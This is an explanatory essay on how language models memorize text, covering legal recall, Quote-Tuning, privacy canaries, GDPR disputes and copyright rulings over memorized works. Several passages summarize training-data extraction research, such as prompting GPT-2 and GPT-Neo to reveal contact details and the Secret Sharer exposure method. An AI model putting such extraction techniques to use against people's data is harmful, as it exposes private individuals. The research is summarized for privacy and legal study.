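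Knowing the law also seems to help models in ways that a copy of the text cannot replace. Zubaer and colleagues found that, across the 32 models they tested, those that recited provisions more accurately also wrote better opinions (rank correlation 0.92, or 0.75 after controlling for general ability). When they gave seven models the full text of nearly all the provisions in the reference answer, scores rose by only 2 to 6 points out of 100, while the gap between Claude Opus 5 and the best open-weight model was 33 points.

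Zubaer and colleagues caution that this does not show that recall causes better opinions. Recall may mainly reflect how much law a model has studied, including commentary and court decisions that explain how to apply a provision. Memory can still guide the search for a provision's text. In one of their methods, a model names the provisions it expects to apply, and software then fetches the text. The largest gain from any search method, about four points, came from combining this step with others.

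For exact quotation, looking a text up is better than recalling it whenever a reliable copy is available. Memory is useful when no such copy is available, and it helps a model know that a passage exists and notice when a quotation looks wrong. However, developers' output filters sometimes block even texts that are free to reproduce. *'The Order in the Horse's Heart'* (2026) reports that Gemini's filter stopped a response that would have involved wording from the King James Bible.

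### Training a model to quote

Most models receive no particular reward for quoting accurately. In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced Quote-Tuning, which rewards a model for using more exact wording from a trusted source it saw in pretraining, in this case Wikipedia. They reasoned that readers have less to check when they know a sentence comes straight from a trusted source.

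The method needs a way to measure quotation automatically. Zhang and colleagues used an existing score that takes every string of 25 consecutive characters in an answer, about four or five words, and looks each one up in an index of Wikipedia:

quoting score = strings found in Wikipedia ÷ all strings in the answer

To build the training data, they had the model answer each of 20,000 questions several times and ranked its answers by this score. For each question, they looked for two answers of similar length with clearly different scores, and labeled the higher-scoring one as preferred and the other as rejected. If several pairs qualified, they kept the pair with the highest average score, and if none did, they dropped the question. Without the limit on length, the training might teach the model to write shorter answers instead of quoting more.

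Both answers come from the model itself. Zhang and colleagues could have used passages of Wikipedia as the preferred answers, but this kind of training works better on text that the model would plausibly write, and a quotation inside a real answer is more likely to fit the question. They then trained the model on the pairs with direct preference optimization, a standard method that minimizes this quantity:

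loss = −log σ( β × [ log(P(preferred) ÷ P₀(preferred)) − log(P(rejected) ÷ P₀(rejected)) ] )

P is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, and P₀ is the probability that the original model gives it. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a setting that scales the comparison. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

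Quote-Tuning raised the average quoting score of Llama 2 7B Chat from 34.9% to 54.5% on new questions like those it was trained on. Telling the original model to rely on Wikipedia raised the score only to 36.2%. Generating 32 answers and keeping the one with the most quotation reached 50.4%, but required much more computation for every question. When the task was to continue a Wikipedia passage, Quote-Tuning raised the base Llama 2 7B from 25.7% to 59.2%, while ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text reached only 29.1%. Much of the wording was evidently in the weights already, and Quote-Tuning made the model more likely to use it.

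The trained model also became somewhat more truthful. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 46.6% to 51.5%. The model declined to answer more often, which can make a model look more truthful than it is, but this cannot explain the 2.6-point rise in its multiple-choice scores. Scores on four tests of general ability fell by 0.7 to 1.6 points.

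None of this shows that the model can recite a statute or a sonnet. The score treats many five-word fragments the same as one long passage, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, and an answer can combine true fragments into a false statement. The reward also doesn't require quotation marks, so a reader needs the index to see which words come from Wikipedia. Scoring the student's sonnet would require checking the whole poem, in order, against a reliable edition.

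The reward also does not depend on who owns the text. If a developer replaced the index of Wikipedia with an index of current novels, the same procedure would train the model to reproduce novels, whose authors may have a copyright claim. Zhang and colleagues therefore want developers to use only trusted, public sources, and they warn that others could adapt the method to extract private information. A developer can control what is rewarded by choosing the index carefully, but the model may still learn other behavior. When Zhang and colleagues tested the model on a different kind of question, they again counted only text from Wikipedia, so the test doesn't show whether a model trained to quote Wikipedia also becomes more likely to repeat other things it has memorized, such as a home address.

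### Learning the rules of conduct

Developers also train models on rules they have written for the models to follow. In 2024, OpenAI introduced a method called deliberative alignment for its o-series models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. A model receives a user's request with the relevant part of OpenAI's safety specification, then writes reasoning that refers to the rules and an answer. A second model that has the specification grades the results, and OpenAI keeps the good ones. OpenAI then deletes the specification from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on what remains, so that the model learns to recall the relevant rules from its weights. Afterward, OpenAI trains the model with reinforcement learning, using a grader with access to the specification to score its answers.

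If OpenAI instead put the specification into every prompt, much as a search tool supplies a statute, the model would have to process a long document again for each request and still find the rule that applies. Anyone running an open-weight model could also leave the specification out.

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution, which describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. When the company published a new version in January 2026, it said that Claude itself uses the document to write training examples, including some meant to help later models learn and understand it. In late 2025 a user, Richard Weiss, got Claude Opus 4.5 to produce a long document about its own values. Amanda Askell, who leads the work on Claude's character at Anthropic, confirmed that the company had trained Claude on a real document of this kind. She said that most of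 the extracted versions were faithful to it, though not always completely accurate. This suggests that the model had memorized much of the text nearly word for word, but she gave no error rate.

These methods probably don't depend on exact recall. In OpenAI's reinforcement learning, the grader sees the answer but not the reasoning, so the score depends on whether the answer follows the rules, however accurately the model recalled their wording. Anthropic's constitution mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour the company wants, so that Claude can apply them to situations the document does not mention. Claude can do that only if it understands the content.

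Exact wording matters more when a rule has a precise boundary. A model that remembers a ban but forgets its exception will refuse people it should help. If it remembers the exception as broader than it is, it will assist people it should turn away, for example by telling an embassy that foreign states may buy any home they like.

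## The privacy case against memorization

Much of the text that developers train on describes people who had no say in its use. Suppose a woman moves house to get away from a violent former partner. Her running club mistakenly posts its membership list online, including her new address, and a developer's software copies the page before the club takes it down. If a model memorizes the address, anyone who can use the model may be able to get it. She didn't agree to this and probably doesn't know about it.

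She also has little chance of undoing it. The club can delete its page and a search engine can drop the link, but the developer can't look up the address in the weights and erase it. If the developer has published the weights, strangers may have thousands of copies that nobody can take back.

Accuracy is an average over many questions, so a developer can tolerate a few wrong answers about birds or statutes. Privacy has to be judged case by case, because revealing the woman's address to the wrong person even once may put her in danger, however many other addresses the model withholds. The developer also gains almost no accuracy by keeping her address, as the worked example for Feldman's theorem showed.

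### Planting a secret in the training data

This argument is strongest if models memorize details that appear only once or a few times. Carlini, Liu and colleagues tested this in *The Secret Sharer* (2018) by planting invented secrets, which they called canaries, in training data. They picked each secret at random, so a model could not work it out from general knowledge. If the model consistently gave the planted secret a higher probability than the alternatives, it had memorized the secret.

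In one experiment, they added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small model, with about 600,000 parameters, on the result. They then calculated how probable the model made that sentence, and did the same for every other nine-digit number, a billion in all. When they ranked the numbers from most to least probable, the planted one came first. They converted the rank into a score called exposure:

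exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the planted secret)

The log₂ of a number is how many times you halve it to reach 1. There are a billion possible nine-digit numbers, and a billion takes about 29.9 halvings, so that is the highest exposure a nine-digit number can have.

| Rank of the planted number | Exposure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 − 0 = 29.9 |
| 1,000 | 29.9 − 10.0 = 19.9 |
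| 1,000,000 | 29.9 − 19.9 = 10.0 |
| 500,000,000 | 29.9 − 28.9 = 1.0 |

Someone guessing without the model would need about 500 million tries on average. If they tried candidates in the order the model ranks them, they would need as many tries as the correct candidate's rank, so each extra point of exposure halves the number of tries.

The model made the planted number about 15 times as probable as the runner-up, which differed from it by one digit. Yet the most probable digit after "The random number is" was 0, and the planted number began with 2. Greedy decoding would therefore have produced a wrong number, so a prefix test using only those words would have missed the memorized secret.

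Ranking every alternative is impractical for longer secrets, so Carlini and colleagues also developed a way to estimate exposure from a sample. To check that the score meant something, they tried to extract nine-digit canaries from many models. They always succeeded when the estimate was above 33 and never when it was below 31. (The estimate can exceed 29.9 if the canary is far ahead of its rivals.)

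Memorization began early. After one pass through the training data, a canary had an exposure of 3, which put it in the top eighth of the ranking. In a test on a smaller dataset, exposure peaked when the model performed best on new text, so excessive training was not the cause. The usual remedies for excessive training didn't prevent extraction. Differential privacy did prevent it, but made the model less accurate.

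Two other models reached nearly the same accuracy with different training settings, but one memorized its canary much more strongly. So although Feldman's argument shows that some memorization is useful, a developer may be able to avoid some memorization with little or no loss of accuracy.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for real secrets. Investigators had published the emails of employees at Enron, a bankrupt energy company, and some contained credit card or social security numbers. The researchers trained a separate model on the emails of each employee who had sent such a number, and extracted three of the ten numbers they looked for.

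Results were more reassuring for Smart Compose, a Google feature that suggests how to finish a sentence in an email. Google trained it on the emails of millions of users. The model showed no measurable memorization of a canary that appeared once among a billion sequences, and a canary that appeared 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, far too low for extraction. A very large training set apparently gives some protection to a detail that appears once. But Smart Compose had only millions of parameters, and larger models memorize more.

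### What language models have leaked

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), the best-known early study of memorization in a general language model, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated a large amount of text with OpenAI's GPT-2, selected 1,800 samples that looked memorized, and confirmed that 604 of them were. Of these, 46 contained names of individuals outside news stories and 32 contained contact details. One included a person's name, email address, phone number, fax number and postal address. Satvaty and colleagues note that the study confirmed the memorization of only about 0.00001% of GPT-2's training data, because people had to check the samples by hand. The true amount was probably much larger.

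Satvaty and colleagues describe a study of Meta's OPT models in which researchers extracted email addresses and phone numbers more easily than postal addresses. Another study found that models could supply a missing detail about someone when the prompt contained other details about them. Larger models and more repetition made this more common, as they do with exact wording.

More recent work has often used old models. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, tested the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo on 1,000 sequences that each appeared once in its training data. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each sequence, generated 20 continuations and kept the most probable one. With the best settings, that continuation matched the next 50 tokens exactly in 51% of cases. The sequences came from a benchmark built for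 extraction research, which probably explains why the share is so high for text that appeared only once. The result is therefore not a good estimate for an average web page.

Al Sahili and colleagues explain that rare text is the main worry because a name and phone number found in only one or two documents might identify someone, whereas a common word found in thousands does not. This is a problem for developers because Feldman's argument for memorization also concerns rare examples.

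None of these figures measures the leakage rate of the chatbots people use in 2026, which could be higher or lower. Those models are much larger, which tends to increase memorization, but their developers clean the data and train the models to refuse some requests.

### When the same kind of fact needs a different answer

A head of state's birthday and a hospital patient's birthday are both personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which covers any information about an identifiable person. Software that deletes every date next to a name would remove the head of state's birthday along with the patient's. It would also miss secrets with typing errors or in unfamiliar formats, a weakness Carlini and colleagues saw in all such filters.

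Whether a fact about a person is private depends on the kind of fact as well as on who the person is. A president's birthday is public, but her medical records are private, unless perhaps an illness prevents her from governing. Voters have a use for her office address but not for the address of her children's school. The answer can also change over time, since a private citizen may become a minister and then return to private life.

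The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity fits these cases. It holds that a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting in which someone shared the information. A patient who gives her birthday to a receptionist expects the pharmacist to see it, but does not expect a stranger to.

A hospital database can follow these norms because it checks who is asking. A model's weights contain no such check, and every user of the model uses the same weights. A cautious developer would therefore want a model to memorize a fact about a person only if anyone may know it, and would leave the patient's birthday in the database, where the pharmacist can look it up.

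The woman's club, rather than the woman herself, put her address online, which weakens the objection that it was already public. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national privacy regulators. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) cites a ruling by the EU's highest court on especially sensitive data, such as health records. Under that ruling, the law treats such data as made public by the person only if she intended this "explicitly and by a clear affirmative action". An address is not in that category, but the EDPB tells regulators to consider for any personal data whether people know it is online at all, and what privacy settings the original website offered.

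### Accuracy and erasure in European law

The GDPR requires organizations to keep personal data accurate. It also gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances, for example when an organization no longer needs it or used it unlawfully. This right has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression, so a president can't use it to erase the record of what she did in office.

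A clerk can find a person's entry in an ordinary database and correct or delete it, but a developer can't find an equivalent entry in a language model. The requirements to correct and to delete personal data may also conflict, because people will go on asking the model about someone after the developer has erased the true facts, and the model may answer with false ones.

Regulators disagree about whether these requirements apply to the model itself. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a 2024 discussion paper that a language model stores no personal data. It reasoned that training breaks text into tokens, and that the weights capture relationships between tokens across the whole collection rather than a record of any one person. On this view, people can demand correction or erasure of a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not of anything in the model.

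The EDPB took a different view in December 2024, in an opinion requested by the Irish regulator. It held that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that regulators must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model is anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in its training set is insignificant, and so is the likelihood that ordinary queries would produce such data, even by accident. Regulators must consider every method that someone is reasonably likely to use, including its cost and the time it takes. A model designed to supply personal data about people in its training set cannot be anonymous.

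The canary experiments support the EDPB's position. If a model ranks the right number first out of a billion, it is hard to argue that the model doesn't contain the number just because nobody can identify the weights that store it. An encrypted file can also contain names without any of them being readable. Hamburg's description is more convincing for a model like Smart Compose, which showed no trace of a detail that appeared once in its training data, though the EDPB's test might well lead to the same result there.

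The test also gives developers a reason to prevent memorization. If a developer trains a model unlawfully but then makes it anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to the model's later operation, as long as that operation involves no personal data. If personal data remain in the model, the earlier breach may affect whether anyone can lawfully use it. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observed that national regulators don't always agree on what counts as anonymous, so they may still reach different conclusions.

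### A false murder story

In August 2024 Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to Silicon UK's *Norwegian Man Files Complaint After ChatGPT Claims He Murdered Children*, it answered that his two young sons had been found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim, and that he had gone to prison for murdering them and trying to murder a third son. The story was false, but ChatGPT got his home town and the number and sex of his children right. Those details may have come from its training data or his other prompts, or they may have been lucky guesses.

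The privacy group noyb filed a complaint in Norway in March 2025, arguing that OpenAI had broken the accuracy rule. It asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the story and fine-tune the model, and it suggested a fine. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), the group had complained the year before about a wrong birthday for a public figure. OpenAI replied that it could block the date for certain prompts but could not correct it.

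An invented statement about someone may not be personal data. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, argues that this depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. The story about Holmen would presumably qualify, since ChatGPT presented it as fact and used his full name. The EDPB's opinion supports this conclusion, because it counts inaccurate information inferred by a model among the personal data that someone might obtain from it.

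Jansen also says that a hallucination is new content, not a copy of an error in the training data. If that is what happened here, there was no false article about Holmen that OpenAI could have deleted to prevent the story.

### Whether forgetting leads to invention

Holmen's case suggests an objection to suppressing personal data. A model that has almost no information about a person may generate false claims about them, and suppression would leave it with almost no information about many more people.

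Removing only some of the facts about a person could be worse than removing none. Suppose a court acquits a surgeon of negligence and she asks a developer to erase the whole case from its model. If the developer removes the verdict but not the accusation, patients who ask the model about her may get the answer that she was guilty.

The risk raised in this objection is real, but Holmen's case is weak evidence for it. There is no sign that OpenAI had suppressed facts about him, and the model had probably learned few to begin with. His case shows that a model can invent a story about a person when it has few facts about them, but it doesn't show how often suppressing facts would cause this.

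A model can also respond "I don't know," as the very small model with the lowest hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis's test nearly always did. For a home address, this is clearly better than a true or false answer. It works less well when a patient wants to check her surgeon's qualifications, or when a private person has the same name as a senator and the model refuses to discuss either.

In those cases the model can look the facts up. OpenAI later changed ChatGPT to search the web when someone asks about a person, and noyb acknowledges that it stopped calling Holmen a murderer. Search also makes corrections easier, since a website's owner can fix an error without anyone retraining a model. But a search tool can find the woman's address too, so the developer still has to decide what the chatbot may look up. If the chatbot finds nothing about a private person, it has to say so rather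 than fill the gap from memory.

noyb does not think this is enough. It argues that the false information may still be in the model, and that the GDPR applies to data a company holds internally as well as to data it shows to users. If the model merely made the story up, there may be no stored falsehood to remove, but the model could still invent another one when search is off.

These replies work better for some facts than for others. A developer can suppress home addresses and have the model refuse to give them, with little loss to anyone. But suppressing facts that the public has good reason to know, such as the surgeon's acquittal, could do more harm than memorizing them if there is no reliable way to look them up.

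### The law in late 2026

Neither complaint had produced a decision by autumn 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, noyb's list of its cases. The complaint about the birthday had been pending in Austria for more than two years. The Holmen complaint, which Ireland's regulator has taken over, had been pending for 20 months.

The EU is considering changes to the GDPR, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus package. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states rejected the Commission's attempt to narrow the definition of personal data.

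They did accept a new article on AI. Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) says it would explicitly let companies develop and run AI using personal data without consent, on the basis of a "legitimate interest". Companies already rely on this ground, but its use for training has been legally contested. Cornelißen reads the article as still requiring a company to weigh its interest against those of the people concerned, who would keep their right to object. But in noyb's *AI*, its founder Max Schrems calls the change "a digital expropriation of Europeans", and the group says the text would automatically assume that the company's interest prevails.

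None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations between the institutions would follow. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in October, in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, that Parliament's political camps were still far apart.

The member states' text has a stricter rule for especially sensitive data, such as medical records. A company could not deliberately collect such data for training under the new exception, and would have to delete any it found. If deletion were technically impossible, Cornelißen explains, the company would have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. A developer who could not remove a patient's diagnosis could leave it in the model and block the model from outputting it. This is close to the solution that noyb rejected for the wrong birthday,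 and it would be unreliable with an open-weight model.

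## The copyright dispute over memorized works

Privacy regulators disagree about whether a model contains the personal data it can reproduce, and courts now face the same question about songs, novels and photographs. Copyright lets authors control copies of their expression (the particular words or form they chose), but not the facts and ideas they express. A chatbot may therefore tell a reader how a current novel ends, but if it reproduces a chapter word for word, it copies the author's expression, and someone may be liable.

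Developers copy books and web pages when they assemble training data, and their chatbots may copy a passage into an answer. The model's weights may also be a copy of any work the model has memorized. More than a hundred pending lawsuits claim that generative AI infringes copyright, and Lemley and Cooper note that most of them challenge the training. Until November 2025, courts and litigants paid little attention to whether the model itself was a copy.

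Whether a model's weights count as a copy of the works it memorized affects how developers can comply with copyright law. If only an output can be a copy, a developer can comply by blocking outputs that reproduce the work. But if the weights are themselves a copy, the copying happened during training, and filtering outputs doesn't undo it. Moving the weights to another server would then make a second copy, and publishing them would give one to everyone who downloads the model. US courts can also order the destruction of infringing copies, which could include a model that was expensive to train.

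### Whether the work is in the weights

Rights holders cite a model's outputs as evidence that it has memorized their works. When The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it alleged that their models had memorized large quantities of its articles. As Cooper and Grimmelmann recount, the complaint showed ChatGPT continuing the opening of a Times article for hundreds of words with only a few scattered changes. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers in Germany, similarly argued that the model must contain song lyrics because ChatGPT reproduced them in response to simple questions.

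According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), OpenAI argued in its defence against GEMA that its models do not store or copy specific training data, and that their parameters reflect patterns learned from the whole training set. It also argued that users are responsible for the outputs because these depend on their prompts. In its public reply to the Times in January 2024, OpenAI called regurgitation a rare bug that it was working to eliminate. Project DISCO, a blog run by a trade association for technology companies, likewise calls memorization a "technical anomaly" that people often mistake for copyright reproduction.

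Some on this side would allow training and enforce copyright on the outputs instead. Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta paid for, points out that copyright still applies to whatever a trained system generates. He argues that training is therefore not necessarily the most effective stage to protect authors.

The rarity of regurgitation is a good argument that it does limited harm, but it doesn't show that a model doesn't contain a particular song. If a model can reproduce a song on request, it contains that song in some form, even if it can't reproduce a million others. It is accurate to describe weights as patterns, but a pattern specific enough to produce a particular text is hard to tell apart from a stored copy.

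Cooper and Grimmelmann go further than most rights holders by arguing that a model that has memorized a work is itself a copy of that work under copyright law. They count a work as memorized if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model. In their view, it doesn't matter who writes the prompt, because the prompt only brings out something that training put there. They also reject the comparison with a video recorder, which copies whatever its owner chooses, because a model is much better at producing some works than others, and the developer's choices in training affect which ones.

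Lemley and Cooper are less sure that courts will agree. US law defines a copy as an object in which a work is "fixed" and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, if necessary with a machine. A DVD meets this definition easily because it plays the same film every time. A model might produce a given page on one try in three, or on one in a billion. Lemley and Cooper find little help in the statute or past cases, and they predict a practical test, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if extracting that work is straightforward. They think this the likeliest outcome under current law but unsatisfying as policy, and they suggest changing the law. (Lemley has represented AI companies in several of these cases, including Meta and Anthropic, but had no clients as of July 2026.)

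The test would make the legal status of a file depend on how skilled other people are at extracting text from it. If someone found an easier way to extract a novel next year, unchanged weights would become a copy of it. Courts would also have to decide how many attempts are too many for the weights to count as a copy. The quotation from *The Great Gatsby* needed fewer than three on average. Ten thousand attempts would be too many for a person typing prompts by hand, but a program could make them overnight.

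### The Munich ruling on song lyrics

On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court decided GEMA's case against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA had asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what a song's chorus was, with web search switched off, so the lyrics in the answers could only have come from the model. Some tests used GPT-4, and others used versions of GPT-4o that GEMA had set up as experts on lyrics.

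The answers were short, and the copyright scholar Andrés Guadamuz calls them "decidedly underwhelming" on his blog TechnoLlama. One contained 25 consecutive words of the song "36 Grad" and another just over 70 words of "Über den Wolken". Some contained only about 15 words of the original, along with invented lines.

The court nevertheless concluded that the model had memorized the songs. It compared the lyrics with the model's answers and decided that the lyrics were too long and complex to match by coincidence. That reasoning is convincing for 70 words of one song but less so for 15, because lyrics rely on stock phrases and rhymes, some of which a model might guess. A matched comparison with lyrics the model had never seen would have been better evidence.

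The court then held that memorization counts as reproduction. German law follows an EU directive that gives authors control over copying "by any means and in any form", and the court found that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained in the model and thus embodied in it". It was enough that people could perceive the lyrics with technical help. It didn't matter whether experts called the memorization storage or learned relationships between words, or that ChatGPT didn't always give the same answer.

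OpenAI's remaining defence was the EU's exception for text and data mining, which lets companies copy works they can lawfully access for computer analysis, unless the rights holder has opted out. The court accepted that the exception covers language models in principle, since a developer has to copy texts to learn about grammar and word use. But memorizing an entire lyric goes beyond analysis, and the court refused to extend the exception to cover it. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court considered the wording too clear to allow a more "technology- and innovation-friendly" reading.

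The court also held OpenAI responsible for ChatGPT's answers. A user who deliberately provokes a model into copying may take on some of that responsibility, but not one who merely asks for a chorus. OpenAI had argued, in effect, that ChatGPT was the user's tool. The court contrasted ChatGPT with an internet radio recorder, a neutral device that copies what its owner selects. Cooper and Grimmelmann similarly contrast a model with a video recorder.

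The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics, in the model and in answers, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. OpenAI also had to disclose its use of the lyrics and the revenue from them, and pay damages. The court rejected only GEMA's claim that ChatGPT had violated songwriters' personality rights by crediting them with garbled versions of their work.

The order is hard to obey through refusals alone. When Guadamuz later asked ChatGPT for the lyrics to "Über den Wolken", it refused because the song was under copyright. A refusal keeps the lyrics out of the answer but does not change the model's weights, which may still contain them by the court's reasoning.

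Guadamuz supports the distinction between analysis and memorization and accepts that parameters can hold a reproduction, but he objects to the condition the court attached to the exception. As he reads the judgment, if developers cannot prevent memorization with the best available methods, the exception doesn't cover training on copyrighted works at all. He thinks the court wrongly assumed that memorization always occurs, and he would make liability depend on outputs because he considers them the only proof of memorization. They aren't quite the only proof, since anyone with the weights can calculate the probability the model assigns to a passage without generating it. But outsiders don't have ChatGPT's weights, so he is largely correct about the proof available to them.

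He also doubts that the songwriters lost much, since anyone can find complete lyrics through a search engine. GEMA would answer that other people's copying is no excuse. Meese notes that the lyrics were not freely available online, or at least not with the rights holders' consent.

OpenAI decided to appeal the German copyright ruling. According to MLex's *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization' question*, the appeal will likely focus on whether memorization inside a model counts as reproduction.

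The same court extended its reasoning to music on 31 July 2026, when it ruled for GEMA in a case about six songs against Suno, a company whose model generates songs from short descriptions. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court found infringement in the training, the model and the outputs. The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA* adds that Suno may no longer produce close imitations of the six songs without permission. Suno also owes damages, according to Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026).

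In the Suno case, the court compared the model to a JPEG picture or an MP3 recording. Both formats discard some of the original data, but everyone still recognizes the result as the same picture or song. The comparison is a good answer to the argument that a model holds only an approximation of a work. It doesn't account for chance in a model's output, because an MP3 file plays the same song every time and a model may not reproduce it every time.

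### The London ruling on photographs

A week before the GEMA ruling, the High Court in London reached the opposite result in a case about the image generator Stable Diffusion. The photo agency Getty Images had sued its developer, Stability AI. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It argued instead that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the country by making the model available there.

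The judge, Joanna Smith, held that an infringing copy can be intangible, such as a file in the cloud, but that it must have contained a copy of the work at some point. She relied on the earlier case *Sony v Ball*, in which a memory chip counted as an infringing copy only while it held the copied data. She found that Stable Diffusion's weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy".

Smith accepted expert evidence that the model could not store all its training images. The training collection took up about 220 terabytes, roughly 64,000 times the size of the model's 3.44 gigabytes of weights. The weights would still have room for a few images that appeared many times, and she acknowledged that such memorization can happen, for example with watermarks. But Getty neither alleged nor proved that the model had memorized any of the photographs in the case.

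Taylor Wessing thinks this difference in evidence decided the two cases. The Munich court had seen the lyrics come out of the model, and Smith had seen nothing comparable. If so, a British poet who could show a chatbot reproducing her poem might still win, because she would have evidence that the weights contained it. The Freelance instead sees a direct contradiction between the two rulings, and this view also has some support. Smith drew a general distinction between storing works and learning statistics from them, which the Munich court had considered irrelevant.

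The two courts also faced different legal questions. The German court could ask whether OpenAI had reproduced the lyrics in any form, while Smith had to decide whether Stability had imported or dealt in an article that was itself an infringing copy. Getty's appeal may clarify British law. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty was asking the Court of Appeal, at a hearing in November 2026, to find Stability liable.

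### A summary about dolphins

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has not yet ruled on generative AI. Its first case on the subject comes from Hungary. The publisher Like Company, which runs local news sites, published an article about a singer called Kozsó and his plan to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user then asked Google's Gemini to summarize the article. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), Gemini described a 25-metre pool and complaints from critics, neither of which was in the article.

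Like Company sued under a right that EU law gives to press publishers. The Munich judges had said this case would settle the questions about language models, which was one reason they didn't refer GEMA's dispute to the Court of Justice. But it may not settle them, because on 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, the advocate general advising the court on the case, recommended that it decline to answer the questions about training. He saw no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. Gemini can also fetch web pages when it answers, so the case is mainly about retrieval.

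Szpunar (2026) gave his views on training anyway, in case the court wants them. He considers that the exception for text and data mining generally permits it, but warns in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional. A developer also can't tell from the general rule what happens if the model memorizes a particular article. The Munich court also accepted that the exception covers much of the work of building a model, but still ruled against OpenAI.

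Szpunar's advice on chatbots' answers is more definite. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he would leave chatbots free to report the facts in an article. An answer may infringe copyright if it reuses the article's form of expression so recognizably that the reader no longer needs the original. The chatbot's provider is responsible if such copying is inherent in its business model, or if it hasn't taken credible and effective measures against it. Rijo reports that the dolphin summary doesn't appear to meet the test for infringement. The opinion doesn't bind the judges, so they may reject any of this.

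The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains a similar duty. Developers that sign its copyright chapter commit to appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards that prevent their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. They must also prohibit infringing uses in their terms of service or, for models under open-source licences, warn users in the documentation. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code, and Meta refused. The commitment concerns outputs, so a developer could meet it with a good filter and still have a model that the Munich court would consider a copy.

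### Fair use in the United States

American developers usually rely on fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Lemley and Cooper say that US courts have not yet decided whether a model is a copy of what it has memorized. Judges have rejected the broader claim that a model infringes merely because its developer trained it on protected works. In the two best-known rulings, the judges considered memorization mainly in terms of what the models output.

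The first was *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in June 2025. Three authors had sued over Anthropic's use of their books to train Claude. Judge William Alsup assumed for the sake of argument that the models had retained "compressed" copies of the books. But the authors did not claim that Claude had ever given an infringing copy to a user, and Anthropic had placed software between the model and its users to prevent this. Alsup held that the training was fair use. He added that the authors would have a different case if the outputs infringed. (Anthropic's collection of pirated books was a separate matter, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle that claim.)

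Alsup's assumption makes the ruling unusually helpful to developers. It suggests that fair use may protect training even if the model memorizes books, as long as the memorized text doesn't reach users. The ruling doesn't establish that the weights are lawful in every setting. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private, so its software can filter memorized text out of responses, whereas anyone could run an open-weight model without such a filter.

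*Kadrey v. Meta*, decided two days later, did involve open-weight models. Meta had trained its Llama models to avoid outputting certain memorized text. An expert for the authors who sued used prompts designed to extract their books, but no model produced more than 50 words and punctuation marks from them. Judge Vince Chhabria concluded that nobody could use Llama to read the books "or otherwise meaningfully access" them. He also found that the authors had presented too little evidence of market harm, which he considered the most important factor, and ruled for Meta. His finding about memorization applies only to those authors' books, and Cooper and colleagues have found that one Llama model memorized some better-known books almost in full.

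The California court gave little weight to Llama's ability to reproduce 50 words of a book, while the Munich court based its findings on answers of roughly 15 to 70 words. This is partly because songs are short. Seventy words may be a large part of a lyric, but 50 words are less than a tenth of one per cent of most novels. The legal tests also differ. Chhabria was considering whether Llama could replace the books, and half a paragraph is no substitute for a novel. In Europe, a short extract can infringe if it contains the author's own creative choices. The Court of Justice held in 2009 that even 11 words from a newspaper article might be enough.

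The US Copyright Office, which advises Congress on copyright, came closer to the German view in a report on AI training that it released in pre-publication form in May 2025. It argued that weights may be copies of works when the model has memorized substantial parts of their protected expression, and that effective limits on a model's output strengthen a developer's case for fair use. The report doesn't bind judges. Its position is that a filter may help make the copies in a model lawful, whereas in the European disputes, relying on filters and finding copies in the model tend to be opposing arguments.

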